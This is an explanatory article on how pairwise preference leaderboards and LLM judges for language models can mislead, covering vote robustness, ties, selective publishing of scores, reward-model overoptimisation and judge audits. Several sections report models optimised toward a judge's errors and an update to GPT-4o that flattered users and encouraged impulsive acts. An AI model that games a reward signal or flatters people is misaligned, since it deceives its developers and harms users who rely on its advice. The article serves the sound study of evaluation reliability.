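A confidence interval describes how the scores would vary if the evaluator drew another random sample of votes. Huang and colleagues' test searches one sample for the votes whose removal would damage the ranking most. When they instead removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 of them, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 runs. On the other datasets, the leader stayed first in every run.

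A lead can be statistically significant and still depend on a small share of the votes. Suppose A wins 5,100 of 10,000 battles against B, which is two standard errors above an even split. Removing 201 of A's wins, or 2% of the votes, reverses the order. If A wins 501,000 of a million battles, the lead is again two standard errors, but removing 0.2% of the votes is enough. Removing a tiny percentage of the votes is therefore normally enough to reverse a narrow lead in a large dataset. Such a reversal shows that the models are close, and is weak evidence that anything is wrong with the votes.

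This also makes the MT-Bench result harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses carefully designed questions and expert annotators. But it also covers only six models, and larger gaps between them could produce the same result.

The test is most useful for finding votes that an evaluator should read. The Decoder quotes Tamara Broderick, the senior author, as suggesting that a voter may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention. GPT-5.1 judged both decisive Chatbot Arena votes to be atypical. That isn't enough reason to delete them, because a voter may sincerely have preferred Vicuna's response, and deleting unpopular choices would bias the ranking towards models that are already favoured. Evaluators should set any rule for excluding votes before they know which model it helps.

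### Arena's ranks and intervals

Arena bases its raw ranks on scores alone and allows no ties in them, so only the rank spread shows the uncertainty. Suppose three models have these scores and confidence intervals:

| Model | Score | Raw rank | Rank spread | Rank under the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 ± 5 | 1 | 1–2 | 1 |
| B | 1,494 ± 5 | 2 | 1–3 | 1 |
| C | 1,488 ± 5 | 3 | 2–3 | 2 |

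B's interval overlaps both others, so B could finish anywhere from first to third. A's interval lies entirely above C's, so C can't be first and A can't be third. The earlier method, which Huang and colleagues describe, gave only the best rank the intervals allowed. Readers would have seen A and B tied for first, with no sign that B might be third.

Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a cautious way to compare them. If the errors in A's and B's scores are independent, the interval for the difference is about ±7 points, so a lead of 8 points would be significant even though the separate intervals overlap.

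The intervals also leave out some sources of error. They usually treat votes as independent, although one visitor may cast several. They measure uncertainty only about the scores that the fit would approach as more votes came in under the same prompts, voters and schedule. In the cycle where A and B meet most often, narrow intervals would support the order A, C, B, even though another schedule would give a different order.

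### Ties

Ties can change the order as well. Huang and colleagues explain that Arena's fit counts each win or loss as two matches with the same result, and each tie as one win and one loss. A tie is therefore worth half a win. Another option is to drop ties, which can produce a different ranking. Suppose two models each have 100 comparisons with the same anchor:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
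| Wins, ties and losses | 30, 60, 10 | 62, 5, 33 |
| Score with a tie as half a win | 0.60 | 0.645 |
| Score without ties | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Share of comparisons not lost | 0.90 | 0.67 |

B comes first if a tie counts as half a win, and A comes first if the evaluator drops ties. Dropping them makes A's score depend on only 40 comparisons, and prompts where voters often see no difference barely affect the result. This breaks prevalence-consistency, because those prompts no longer count in proportion to how often they occur. Giving a tie a fixed value avoids the problem. Half a win is reasonable if voters who see no difference would choose either response equally often. A company that mainly wants to avoid annoying its existing users could count a tie as a full win, which means ranking models by the share of comparisons they don't lose.

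Ties may be too common to ignore. Nath and colleagues found that about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used training dataset, contained responses with equal scores. Some evaluators add a parameter to the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how often ties occur. RoboArena, the public robot leaderboard that Badithela and colleagues analyze, does this.

### Near-duplicate models

Many developers release several versions of the same model, and these can change how other models rank. If an exact copy of C is added to the earlier cycle, again with equal numbers of comparisons, B usually beats two of its three opponents and A usually loses to two of its three. The average win rates become 0.57 for B, 0.50 for each copy of C, and 0.43 for A. An equally weighted Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models in the same order, so adding the copy moves B from a three-way tie to first place.

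The effect can occur without a cycle. Adding weak models to the list would help the steady model from the start of this section, and adding strong ones would help the uneven model. Badithela and colleagues found a real example in RoboArena. One Bradley–Terry method ranked program E above program F when it compared four programs but reversed their order when it compared seven, even though the data on E and F were the same.

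A developer could exploit this. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Perlitz and colleagues, which examined leaderboards that rank models by how many others they beat on each test. Suppose two models each win one of two tests, and so average 50%. If the first model's developer adds nine slightly weaker copies of it, the original beats all ten opponents on the test it already won and nine of ten on the other. Its average rises to 95%, while the other model's stays at 50%. Human preference votes are less vulnerable to this trick, because a model would win only slightly more than half of its comparisons with a near-copy of itself.

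An evaluator can reduce the effect of duplicates by fixing the mixture of opponents in advance and giving each family of similar models an equal share, however many versions it contains. The evaluator then has to decide which models are similar enough to count as one family. The mixture also becomes outdated as new models appear, and replacing it makes old and new scores harder to compare.

### Alternatives and what they give up

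Comparing every pair of models avoids dependence on a single anchor. Xu and colleagues did this and fitted Bradley–Terry scores with a correction for length. Their ranking ordered 13 of 190 pairs differently from Arena's human ranking, while length-controlled AlpacaEval, which uses one anchor, ordered 17 differently. The improvement is small, and it requires many more comparisons. Adding a new model to a list of 427 would mean comparing it with all 427.

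To make fewer comparisons, Xu and colleagues propose choosing each opponent based on the new model's results so far, as in a Swiss chess tournament. A new model would then need about nine opponents from a list of 427. In their experiment, this method gave almost the same agreement with people as comparing every pair. But because each choice depends on earlier results, an unusual early result could affect both the next opponents and the final score where the Bradley–Terry model is false.

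Another approach is to look for a Condorcet winner, a model that beats every other model in more than half of their battles. The winner doesn't depend on the schedule if there are enough votes on each pair, and it doesn't change when copies of losing models are added. In an early set of Arena votes, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model, although the preferences as a whole didn't form a consistent order.

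A Condorcet winner may not exist, as in the cycle. When one does, it may not have the highest average win rate. Among the condolence letters, the brief one beat each of the others, but the warm one had the higher average. The Condorcet rule also ignores the size of each win, so it is not prevalence-consistent. It needs many votes because it treats each pair separately. Arena's 427 models form 90,951 pairs, so even if its 9.2 million votes were spread evenly, each pair would have only about 100, with a standard error of around 5 percentage points. That is too large to separate most leading models. The Bradley–Terry model needs fewer votes because it combines evidence from all the pairs. Arena's reasons for using it include efficient computation and easy extension to style control.

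Game-theoretic methods deal with cycles by choosing a lottery over models, as Khalaf and colleagues do. The basic version chooses probabilities so that no opponent wins more than half of its battles against the lottery. In the cycle, each model gets a probability of one third. If someone adds a copy of C, C and its copy share that third, and the probabilities of A and B don't change. This solves the problem of duplicates, but the result isn't a ranking. If one model beats every other, it gets all the probability and the rest are left unranked. The lottery also exaggerates small differences between leading models. With two models, an increase in one model's win rate from 49% to 51% moves its probability from zero to one.

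Evaluators can also settle for a partial ranking. AnyRank tests pairs of programs one after another and reports an order only where the evidence is strong enough, while limiting the chance that any reported order is wrong. With 5,106 trials of seven robot programs, it put five in a single group above the other two, while the Bradley–Terry methods ranked all seven. Its guarantee covers average performance on independent trials, so an evaluator applying it to language models would first have to decide what to average, including which opponents to count and how much weight to give each. A partial ranking is less convenient for a buyer who has to choose one model, but if the evidence doesn't separate five candidates, the buyer can choose the cheapest of them.

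## What happens when models are selected or trained on the metric

A developer who uses a preference-based metric to choose which version of a model to release, or to train the next version, can make the metric less reliable, because its errors then influence which models exist. A metric that ranked last year's models correctly may rank this year's wrongly, even with the same judge and prompts. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. A buyer who only chooses among existing models doesn't have this effect on the metric.

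### Publishing only the best score

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, each score has a standard error of 10 points, and the developer publishes only the highest score. The highest of ten values drawn from the same bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score is about 15 points too high. Selecting the highest score causes this error, even though every vote is genuine and each score is unbiased on its own.

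| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess, standard error of 10 | Expected excess, standard error of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

On the Elo scale used in chess, a model with a 15-point lead wins only about 52% of battles, but among Arena's closely matched top models, 15 points can move a model up several places in the ranking.

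Usually the versions also differ in quality. If their true scores and the measurement error each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of ten measured scores will be about 22 points above the average, and about half of that lead will be luck. With enough new votes on the chosen version, its score should fall by about 11 points and then stay there.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated who could do this on Arena. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 unnamed models that seemed to be Meta's, tested shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 that seemed to be Google's, but none from academic labs. They identified the developers by asking the models who had made them, which is only roughly reliable. Arena let developers withdraw these models without publishing their scores. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models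 compete on the site.

In a test reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena, to see how much luck could matter. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores give no evidence of a difference. That is true, but a developer who could publish either score would still choose 1,069. If the intervals are the usual 95% ones, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and publishing the higher of two adds about 6 points on average.

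The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, and their paper gives two different results, about 50 points from 20 versions and about 100 points from 10. LMArena objected that the simulation drew scores from bell curves with an arbitrary spread. In its own simulation, the gain was around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the gain in the table above for a standard error of 5, a plausible figure for 3,000 votes. A 50-point gain from 20 versions would need scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than chance would produce with that many votes.

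*Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note on the simulation, adds that developers also gain by finding a version that really is better, and that helping them do so is part of a benchmark's job. This is a fair reply to one of Singh and colleagues' examples, in which a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer can test several versions. If the winning version really is better than the other developer's single entry, the leaderboard ranks the two correctly. The arrangement is still unfair to the other developer, who may have had an even better version but no chance to find out.

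Both of Zhang and Ranganath's conditions concern the true win rate, so a lucky score doesn't violate either. But the estimated win rate is biased, because the published votes are no longer a random sample of the votes on equally good versions.

### Unequal sampling and training on Arena's data

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. Even with Arena's reweighting, a model with a tenth of the battles has a standard error about three times as large, so luck affects its rank more.

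LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. It also disputed the claim that open-source models had received only about 9% of the data, putting the share for open models at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately from models with only their weights published. They estimated 8.9% for the first group and 29.7% for the second, or 38.6% in total.

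Under the policy that LMArena (2025) published in September, a model was still more likely to appear if its score was higher or more uncertain. By October 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models typically had equal chances of appearing, with adjustments "for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". The adjustments leave Arena a lot of discretion.

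Singh and colleagues also worried about what developers learn from the battles. A developer who serves a model through its own interface receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. When Cohere ran three versions at once, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Those prompts are useful because some recur. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, or about 9% counting near-duplicates.

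To estimate how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. GPT-4o then judged each copy against Llama 3.1 8B on a 500-prompt version of Arena-Hard, built from difficult Arena prompts.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
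|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, stayed almost flat, so Singh and colleagues warn of overfitting to Arena. LMArena answered that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts with no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much on Arena itself.

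The experiment is good evidence that Arena's data helps with prompts like Arena's. It is weaker evidence of overfitting, because a model can learn to write much better responses without learning more of the facts an exam tests. A more direct test would compare the three copies on prompts from another use, such as a company's customer service. If the gain disappeared there, the condition on prompts would have failed. The metric would still correctly measure the preferences of Arena's visitors, but training would have made results on their prompts a poorer guide to results on other people's.

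Retiring models can also distort a ranking. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation, the kind of task changed halfway through, and removing one of four models at that point, so that it was compared only on the old tasks, changed the final order. Retirement was somewhat more common for open models (88–89%) than for proprietary ones (80%). Arena has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. The list makes the problem easier to see, but retired models still get no votes on newer prompts.

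### The Llama 4 model that people couldn't download

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, but the model with that name on Arena was an experimental version. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the downloadable version, and announced changes to its rules.

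Voters rated responses from an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, so the score did not measure the model that people downloaded, which was different. Nothing suggests that the voters were insincere or that Arena miscounted their votes.

This failure is separate from the luck involved in testing 27 versions, and collecting fresh votes would not fix it. Suppose the experimental version would win 60% of its battles in the long run and the downloadable one would win 50%. Fresh votes on the experimental version would remove the luck from its score, but its win rate would still be about 10 points higher than the downloadable version's.

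Arena now requires a developer who wants a leaderboard score before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The September 2025 policy did not include these rules, but they were in place by April 2026.

### Training towards a judge's mistakes

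Training on scores from a reward model or an LLM judge makes high-scoring responses more common, including overrated ones. Suppose a model writes three kinds of email, and the judge scores two of them accurately but greatly overrates the third, which is gushing. Training on the judge's scores would make the gushing emails more common.

| | Clear | Curt | Gushing | Win rate with voters | Win rate with the judge |
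|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the anchor, voters | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | | |
| Chance of beating the anchor, judge | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | | |
| Share before training | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.449 | 0.456 |
| Share early in training | 85% | 5% | 10% | 0.545 | 0.615 |
| Share late in training | 15% | 5% | 80% | 0.265 | 0.825 |

Before training, the judge's win rate is less than a percentage point too high. A developer who checked it against voters on 500 emails would see about five gushing ones and conclude that the judge was excellent. Early training helps, because the model replaces curt emails with clear ones. Later the model shifts toward gushing emails, and the judge's score keeps rising while voters like the model less and less.

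In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, because collecting human votes at every stage would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, then optimised a language model's responses against a smaller model. As optimisation went on, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

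One of their methods was to generate n responses and keep the one that the smaller reward model scored highest. The gain in the gold score followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen responses have moved from what the model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is log n − (n − 1)/n for this method. The constant α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β how quickly the errors catch up. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, that is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 responses per prompt. For reinforcement learning, the other method, they fitted d(α − β log d). Because the gold standard was itself a model, these curves show how overoptimisation develops, but they can't tell a developer when people would start to prefer an earlier version.

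In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) used a more recent LLM judge, Umbrela, to reorder the results of the 60 best systems from a 2024 search competition. Umbrela grades how relevant a document is to a query. They scored the new lists from 0 to 1, once with Umbrela's grades and once with grades from people. The reordering improved the results according to people, but twelve of the systems now scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's grades and only 0.68 to 0.72 with people's grades.

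This corresponds to the early stage of training in the email example, when both scores have risen but the judge's has risen too far. Reordering can't go as wrong as training, because it only rearranges documents the system has already found, while training can produce entirely new responses. Researchers have obtained high win rates on automatic benchmarks with responses that contained no useful information.

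The condition that fails is accurate estimation of the preference probability. The estimate was already wrong for gushing emails before training, but such emails were too rare to affect the ranking.

### When the same judge trains and tests

The search experiment also tested circularity, which is Dietz and colleagues' term for using the same judge to help build systems and then rank them. With the original systems, Umbrela's ranking differed from the human ranking on about 8% of pairs of systems. After Umbrela had reordered every system's results, the rankings differed on 18% of pairs. Among the top 20 systems, where a researcher would want to show that a new system is the best, the rank correlation fell to 0.44, which means that the rankings differed on about 28% of pairs.

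These figures are for relevance grades, and the percentages may differ for preferences between chatbots, but the underlying problem is the same. If every developer removes the faults that a judge can detect, the remaining differences in its scores are a poor measure of the faults it misses. If only one developer uses the judge, that developer's model gains an advantage in the scores but may be no better for users. One of the original search systems already contained an LLM evaluator, and that system scored 0.81 when Umbrela graded it but only 0.63 when people did.

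Circularity can happen by accident, because developers may unknowingly train on data that came from the judge. It can also happen with human feedback. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

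The news summary *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports OpenAI's explanation that adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the influence of other rewards. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but the company released it because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Interconnects AI notes that these tests measured thumbs ratings as well as the time people spent in the app. OpenAI had therefore used the same kind of rating in both training the update and deciding to release it.

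Thumbs ratings and A/B tests aren't pairwise votes, but a pairwise test with the same users could have gone wrong in the same way. The problem was the preference being measured, since the prompts and users were the intended ones and the responses came from the model that OpenAI later released. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, 60% of users might initially like a reply that encourages them to quit their job, but only 30% might still like it a month later. A metric based on immediate ratings would show 60% no matter how many ratings were collected.

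### Which remedies work against which failures

The best way to correct a lucky score is to collect fresh votes and drop the old ones. In May 2025, LMArena planned that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. In September, it began to mark every model that had been tested anonymously before release. It calls these scores "preliminary" until enough fresh votes have arrived.

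The policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough or commit Arena to dropping the earlier ones. If a score based on 3,000 votes is 11 points too high, adding 2,000 fresh votes still leaves it about 6.6 points too high. Dropping the earlier votes would remove the whole excess immediately. Arena has dropped earlier votes at least once. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards, though its changelog gives no reason.

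Fresh prompts also keep a developer from benefiting by memorizing old ones. They don't help much if the developer has trained on thousands of similar prompts, or if the judge makes the same mistakes on new prompts as on old ones.

To guard against circularity, Dietz and colleagues recommend reserving one family of language models for evaluation and keeping it out of every system under test. They warn that different families learn from overlapping data, so a reserved judge may share some of the training judge's biases. A panel of judges from several families, excluding any related to the model being judged, is safer. Keeping the judges and their prompts secret and changing them regularly also helps. But a developer who consults the reserved judge after every training run and keeps the version it ranks highest is selecting on that judge too. The reserved judge should be used rarely, ideally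 once, after the developer has chosen the version to release.

Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a language model's verdict first tended to agree with it, even when it was clearly wrong. Evaluators should therefore collect human votes before showing anyone the judge's verdict, so that the votes provide an independent check.

Using several measures can reveal a model that has improved on only one of them, but each measure has its own weaknesses. Until September 2026, one score on Arena's agent leaderboard measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction. Arena changed the score because models got no credit for avoiding mistakes. A model trained on the old version might have raised its score by making more mistakes that were easy to fix.

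Limits on private testing only partly remove the gain from luck. Singh and colleagues suggest allowing perhaps three versions at a time. With a standard error of 10 points, a developer who publishes the highest-scoring of three equally good versions still gains 8.5 points on average, compared with 15.4 for the highest-scoring of ten. Collecting four times as many votes on each of the ten versions would reduce the gain slightly more, to 7.7 points. A limit does more to prevent a few companies from collecting most of the data.

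Arena hasn't adopted such a limit, and its policy allows several versions "subject to our system's constraints". By the time it had about three million votes, it had run over 300 tests of unreleased models alongside more than 400 public ones, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*. Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, which may make it reluctant to restrict them.

Singh and colleagues' other proposal, publishing the score of every version tested, would help readers more because they could then correct for repeated testing. Suppose ten versions are all exactly as good as a rival whose score is known precisely. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one of them looks significantly better is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With a standard error of 10 points, a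 version would then have to lead the rival by about 26 points instead of 16.

The Bonferroni correction prevents false claims of a lead, but it doesn't adjust the published score. A reader who can see all ten scores can estimate how much of their spread is due to luck. If luck accounts for half of the variance, the best version's lead over the average should be cut in half, from 22 points to 11 in the earlier example. Readers can't do either calculation if the developer publishes only one of the ten scores.

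Correcting for repeated testing would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because users really did give it good ratings. OpenAI would have needed later evidence, such as reports from the same users after a few weeks on whether the advice had helped them.

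## Testing a metric against fresh human votes

Selection or training can distort a metric while its scores still look plausible, so the evaluator has to compare it with new human votes to detect the distortion. Most published comparisons report a single number, such as "85% agreement" or "a correlation of 0.98". A metric can reach either figure and still be unable to rank two closely matched models correctly.

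### Agreement on single comparisons

Exact agreement is the share of comparisons in which the metric and the voter choose the same response. It can be high even for a metric that ignores the content of the responses. For example, if voters prefer model A's response to model B's in 80 of 100 comparisons, a metric that always picks A agrees with 80% of the votes.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

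κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect by chance if the judge and the voters kept their overall shares of verdicts but chose independently of each other. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

For the judge that always picks A, pₑ is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so kappa is 0. Another judge might also agree with 80 of the 100 votes, but pick A 80 times and B 20 times. Its pₑ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so its kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38.

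Kappa still doesn't show whether the judge's errors favour one model. In the earlier example with 100 votes, the judge whose errors all went against the winner ranked the wrong model first, yet it has a kappa of 0.80. The judge whose errors were balanced between the models ranked them correctly but has a kappa of only 0.39.

### An audit of 21 judges

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran the largest audit of these statistics, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with expert votes, JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which the dataset marks one response as better.

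| Benchmark | Exact agreement | Kappa | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 10.2 points |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than exact agreement for every judge, including the newest. Norman and colleagues attribute this to chance agreement, which they put at about a third. But with that level of chance agreement, 85% exact agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, and they report about 0.48. Ties probably explain most of the remaining gap. They exclude comparisons that the voter called a tie from exact agreement but appear to include them in kappa, so the drop overstates how much of the agreement was due to chance.

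Kappa also depends on the order in which the evaluator puts the responses in each pair. If the software that loads RewardBench always puts the better response first, the correct label is always "first". Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, and any judge that makes a mistake gets a kappa of zero. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomizing the order, as RewardBench's own script for LLM judges does.

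They also measured test–retest reliability, which is how consistently a judge gives the same verdicts when it repeats the same comparisons. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.988, yet these two judges had the largest position biases, at 0.192 and 0.125. (The bias is the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins that go to one position.) A judge can be both reliable and biased, since one that always picked the response on the left would be perfectly repeatable. The exact size of Qwen's bias is doubtful, though, because it changed its verdict on only 18.9% of comparisons when the responses swapped places. Without ties, that could produce a bias of at most 0.095.

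Showing every pair in both orders cancels this bias in the win rates, although inconsistent verdicts still add noise. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no bias (0.004).

The best judge on one benchmark may be mediocre on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, partly because MT-Bench barely separates the judges. Their kappas are about 0.7 points apart on average, while each has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. The benchmarks also test different things, so a judge that predicts popular but incorrect choices may do well on preferences and badly on correctness.

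A judge's agreement with people also depends on the type of output. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on documents averaging more than 9,000 tokens, compared with a few hundred in most earlier benchmarks. Without a rubric, GLM-5.1 agreed with experts on 75% of comparisons when judging the content of scientific surveys, but on only 51% when judging insight in medical reviews.

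Norman and colleagues propose a minimum protocol for anyone who wants to use an LLM judge:

- report kappa, or a similar corrected statistic, beside exact agreement;
- run every pair in both orders and report the position bias;
- repeat the test at least three times, without reusing stored outputs;
- use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness;
- if test–retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

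These checks take little effort and would catch some bad judges. But none of them compares a ranking of models with a human ranking, so a judge could pass all five and still favour its own model.

### Why a high rank correlation can mislead

Evaluators who do compare rankings usually report Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, the formula is

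ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

Suppose 40 models fall into eight tiers of five, with large gaps between the tiers and small ones within them. A metric puts every model in the right tier but orders the models within each tier at random. The squared rank differences then add up to 20 per tier on average, or 160 across all eight, so Spearman's ρ averages 1 − (6 × 160)/63,960, or 0.985.

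| Test of the metric | Average result |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation across all 40 models | 0.985 |
| Pairs in the right order, all models | 95% |
| Pairs in the right order, same tier | 50% |
| Best model ranked first | 20% |

The same could be true of many published correlations. *Decentralized Arena* (2026), for example, reports up to 97% correlation with human judgments across 66 models. If a metric sorted 66 models correctly into six tiers of 11 but ordered the models within each tier at random, its rank correlation would also average 0.97. The reported correlation therefore doesn't show whether *Decentralized Arena* orders similar models better than chance.

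A more useful test groups pairs of models by the size of the gap between their human scores and reports the metric's accuracy for each group. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model can then check the accuracy for small gaps.

### Agents of nearly equal quality

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested a language model judge on customer-service agents, which use tools to handle requests such as changing a flight. A language model played the customer, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the conversations. The researchers compared Claude's average grade for each of 25 agents with how often that agent completed the task, which they checked mainly by inspecting the resulting database. The test therefore measures whether the judge's ranking predicts task success, not human votes.

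The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. The judge misordered 0.9% of the 211 pairs of agents whose success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, and 31% (27) of the 87 closer pairs. The confidence interval for the 31% figure is wide, from 11.6% to 50.0%, because the same few models appear in many of the pairs. Among the top 11 agents, none of the four judges tested had a statistically significant correlation with success.

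Some of the 31% may come from errors in the measured success rates. Most agents' rates have a standard error of about 4 points. If two agents are measured 5 points apart and their errors are independent, their true order is the opposite of the measured one nearly one time in five. Bodhwani and colleagues reject this explanation because different judges often reversed different pairs. This is hard to reconcile with their other statements that the judges reversed the same pairs and that the limit comes from the resolution of the success measure.

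Averaging all four judges didn't help, since the average also got 27 pairs wrong. Declining to rank a pair when the difference in grades was within the sampling noise reduced the error rate on the remaining close pairs to 14.8%, but left more than half of the close pairs unranked.

Three people also rated 150 of the conversations for satisfaction. Claude Opus 4.8's grades had a correlation of 0.85 with theirs, about as high as the correlation among the three people's ratings. Yet 23 of the 40 conversations they found satisfying had failed, almost the same failure rate as in the whole sample. A satisfaction metric would pass this test against human ratings, but a company that wants its customers' flights changed would still need to measure separately whether they were changed.

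### Arena's AutoEval

Arena's AutoEval is meant to stand in for human votes on a public leaderboard. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), it went live on 30 July 2026. It gives a new model a score within an hour, whereas votes take days to arrive. Arena labels the score "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

Arena trained the underlying reward model on millions of its visitors' votes. The training combines a large stock of old votes with recent ones because users' expectations of a good response change. It also has to treat ties separately, since a voter may call a tie when both responses are good or both are bad. Arena reports that the text version predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than LLM judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which do poorly when neither response is clearly better.

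To score a new model, Arena follows four steps:

1. It samples real prompts and responses from battles on the site.
2. It has the new model answer the same prompts, and puts its responses in place of one side of each battle.
3. The reward model scores both responses, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into a probability. If the probability is 0.6, the new model gets 0.6 of a vote and its opponent 0.4.
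4. Arena combines these fractional votes with the human votes on other models and calculates scores in the usual way.

Fractional votes are a good choice for ranking, because they don't count a narrow preference as a full win.

Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released after that date. The rank correlation with the later human scores was above 0.98, and most AutoEval scores were well within the confidence intervals of the human scores. In head-to-head comparisons across more than 40 models, AutoEval chose the better model over 90% of the time when the gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15. When the gap was within 5 points, the human votes couldn't separate the models, so there was no reliable order to test against.

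The results by gap are the strongest part of this evidence, because a correlation of 0.98 is no better than that of the metric that shuffled its tiers. A 10-point lead means winning only about 51.4% of battles, so 90% accuracy on pairs that close would be remarkable, but the figure may cover every pair more than 10 points apart, including pairs hundreds of points apart. Suppose there were 700 such pairs, 50 of them between 10 and 15 points apart. If AutoEval ordered those 50 at random and the rest correctly, it would still be right on about 96% of the 700. Separate accuracy figures for gaps of 5–10 and 10–15 points would show how well it orders closely matched models.

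The test also checks some of the conditions for a correct ranking better than others.

| Condition | Does Arena's test check it? |
|---|---|
| The metric predicts voters' preferences | Yes, on average over each new model's battles, though errors on different topics could cancel out |
| Its errors don't favour particular models | Mostly, because favouritism would separate a model's AutoEval score from its human score |
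| The prompts match the intended use | Only if that use resembles Arena's |
| The voters are the intended ones | Only if they resemble Arena's visitors |
| The responses are those that users will get | Partly, because the new model writes fresh responses, but possibly with different settings from the public product |
| The opponents are the right ones | No, because both scores rely on Arena's mix of opponents |
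| The metric survives selection and training | No |

The row on favouritism covers only "most" models, so a few models' AutoEval scores could still be far from their human scores. If so, readers would want to know whether those models had anything in common, such as a developer or a writing style, which an average across 40 models wouldn't show.

The last row matters more as more people use AutoEval. When Arena ran the test, most developers presumably had no AutoEval scores to aim for. Arena now suggests using AutoEval to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool, which would favour models that the reward model overrates. Arena says it can aim AutoEval at particular domains by choosing the prompts. Each domain would need its own comparison with human votes.

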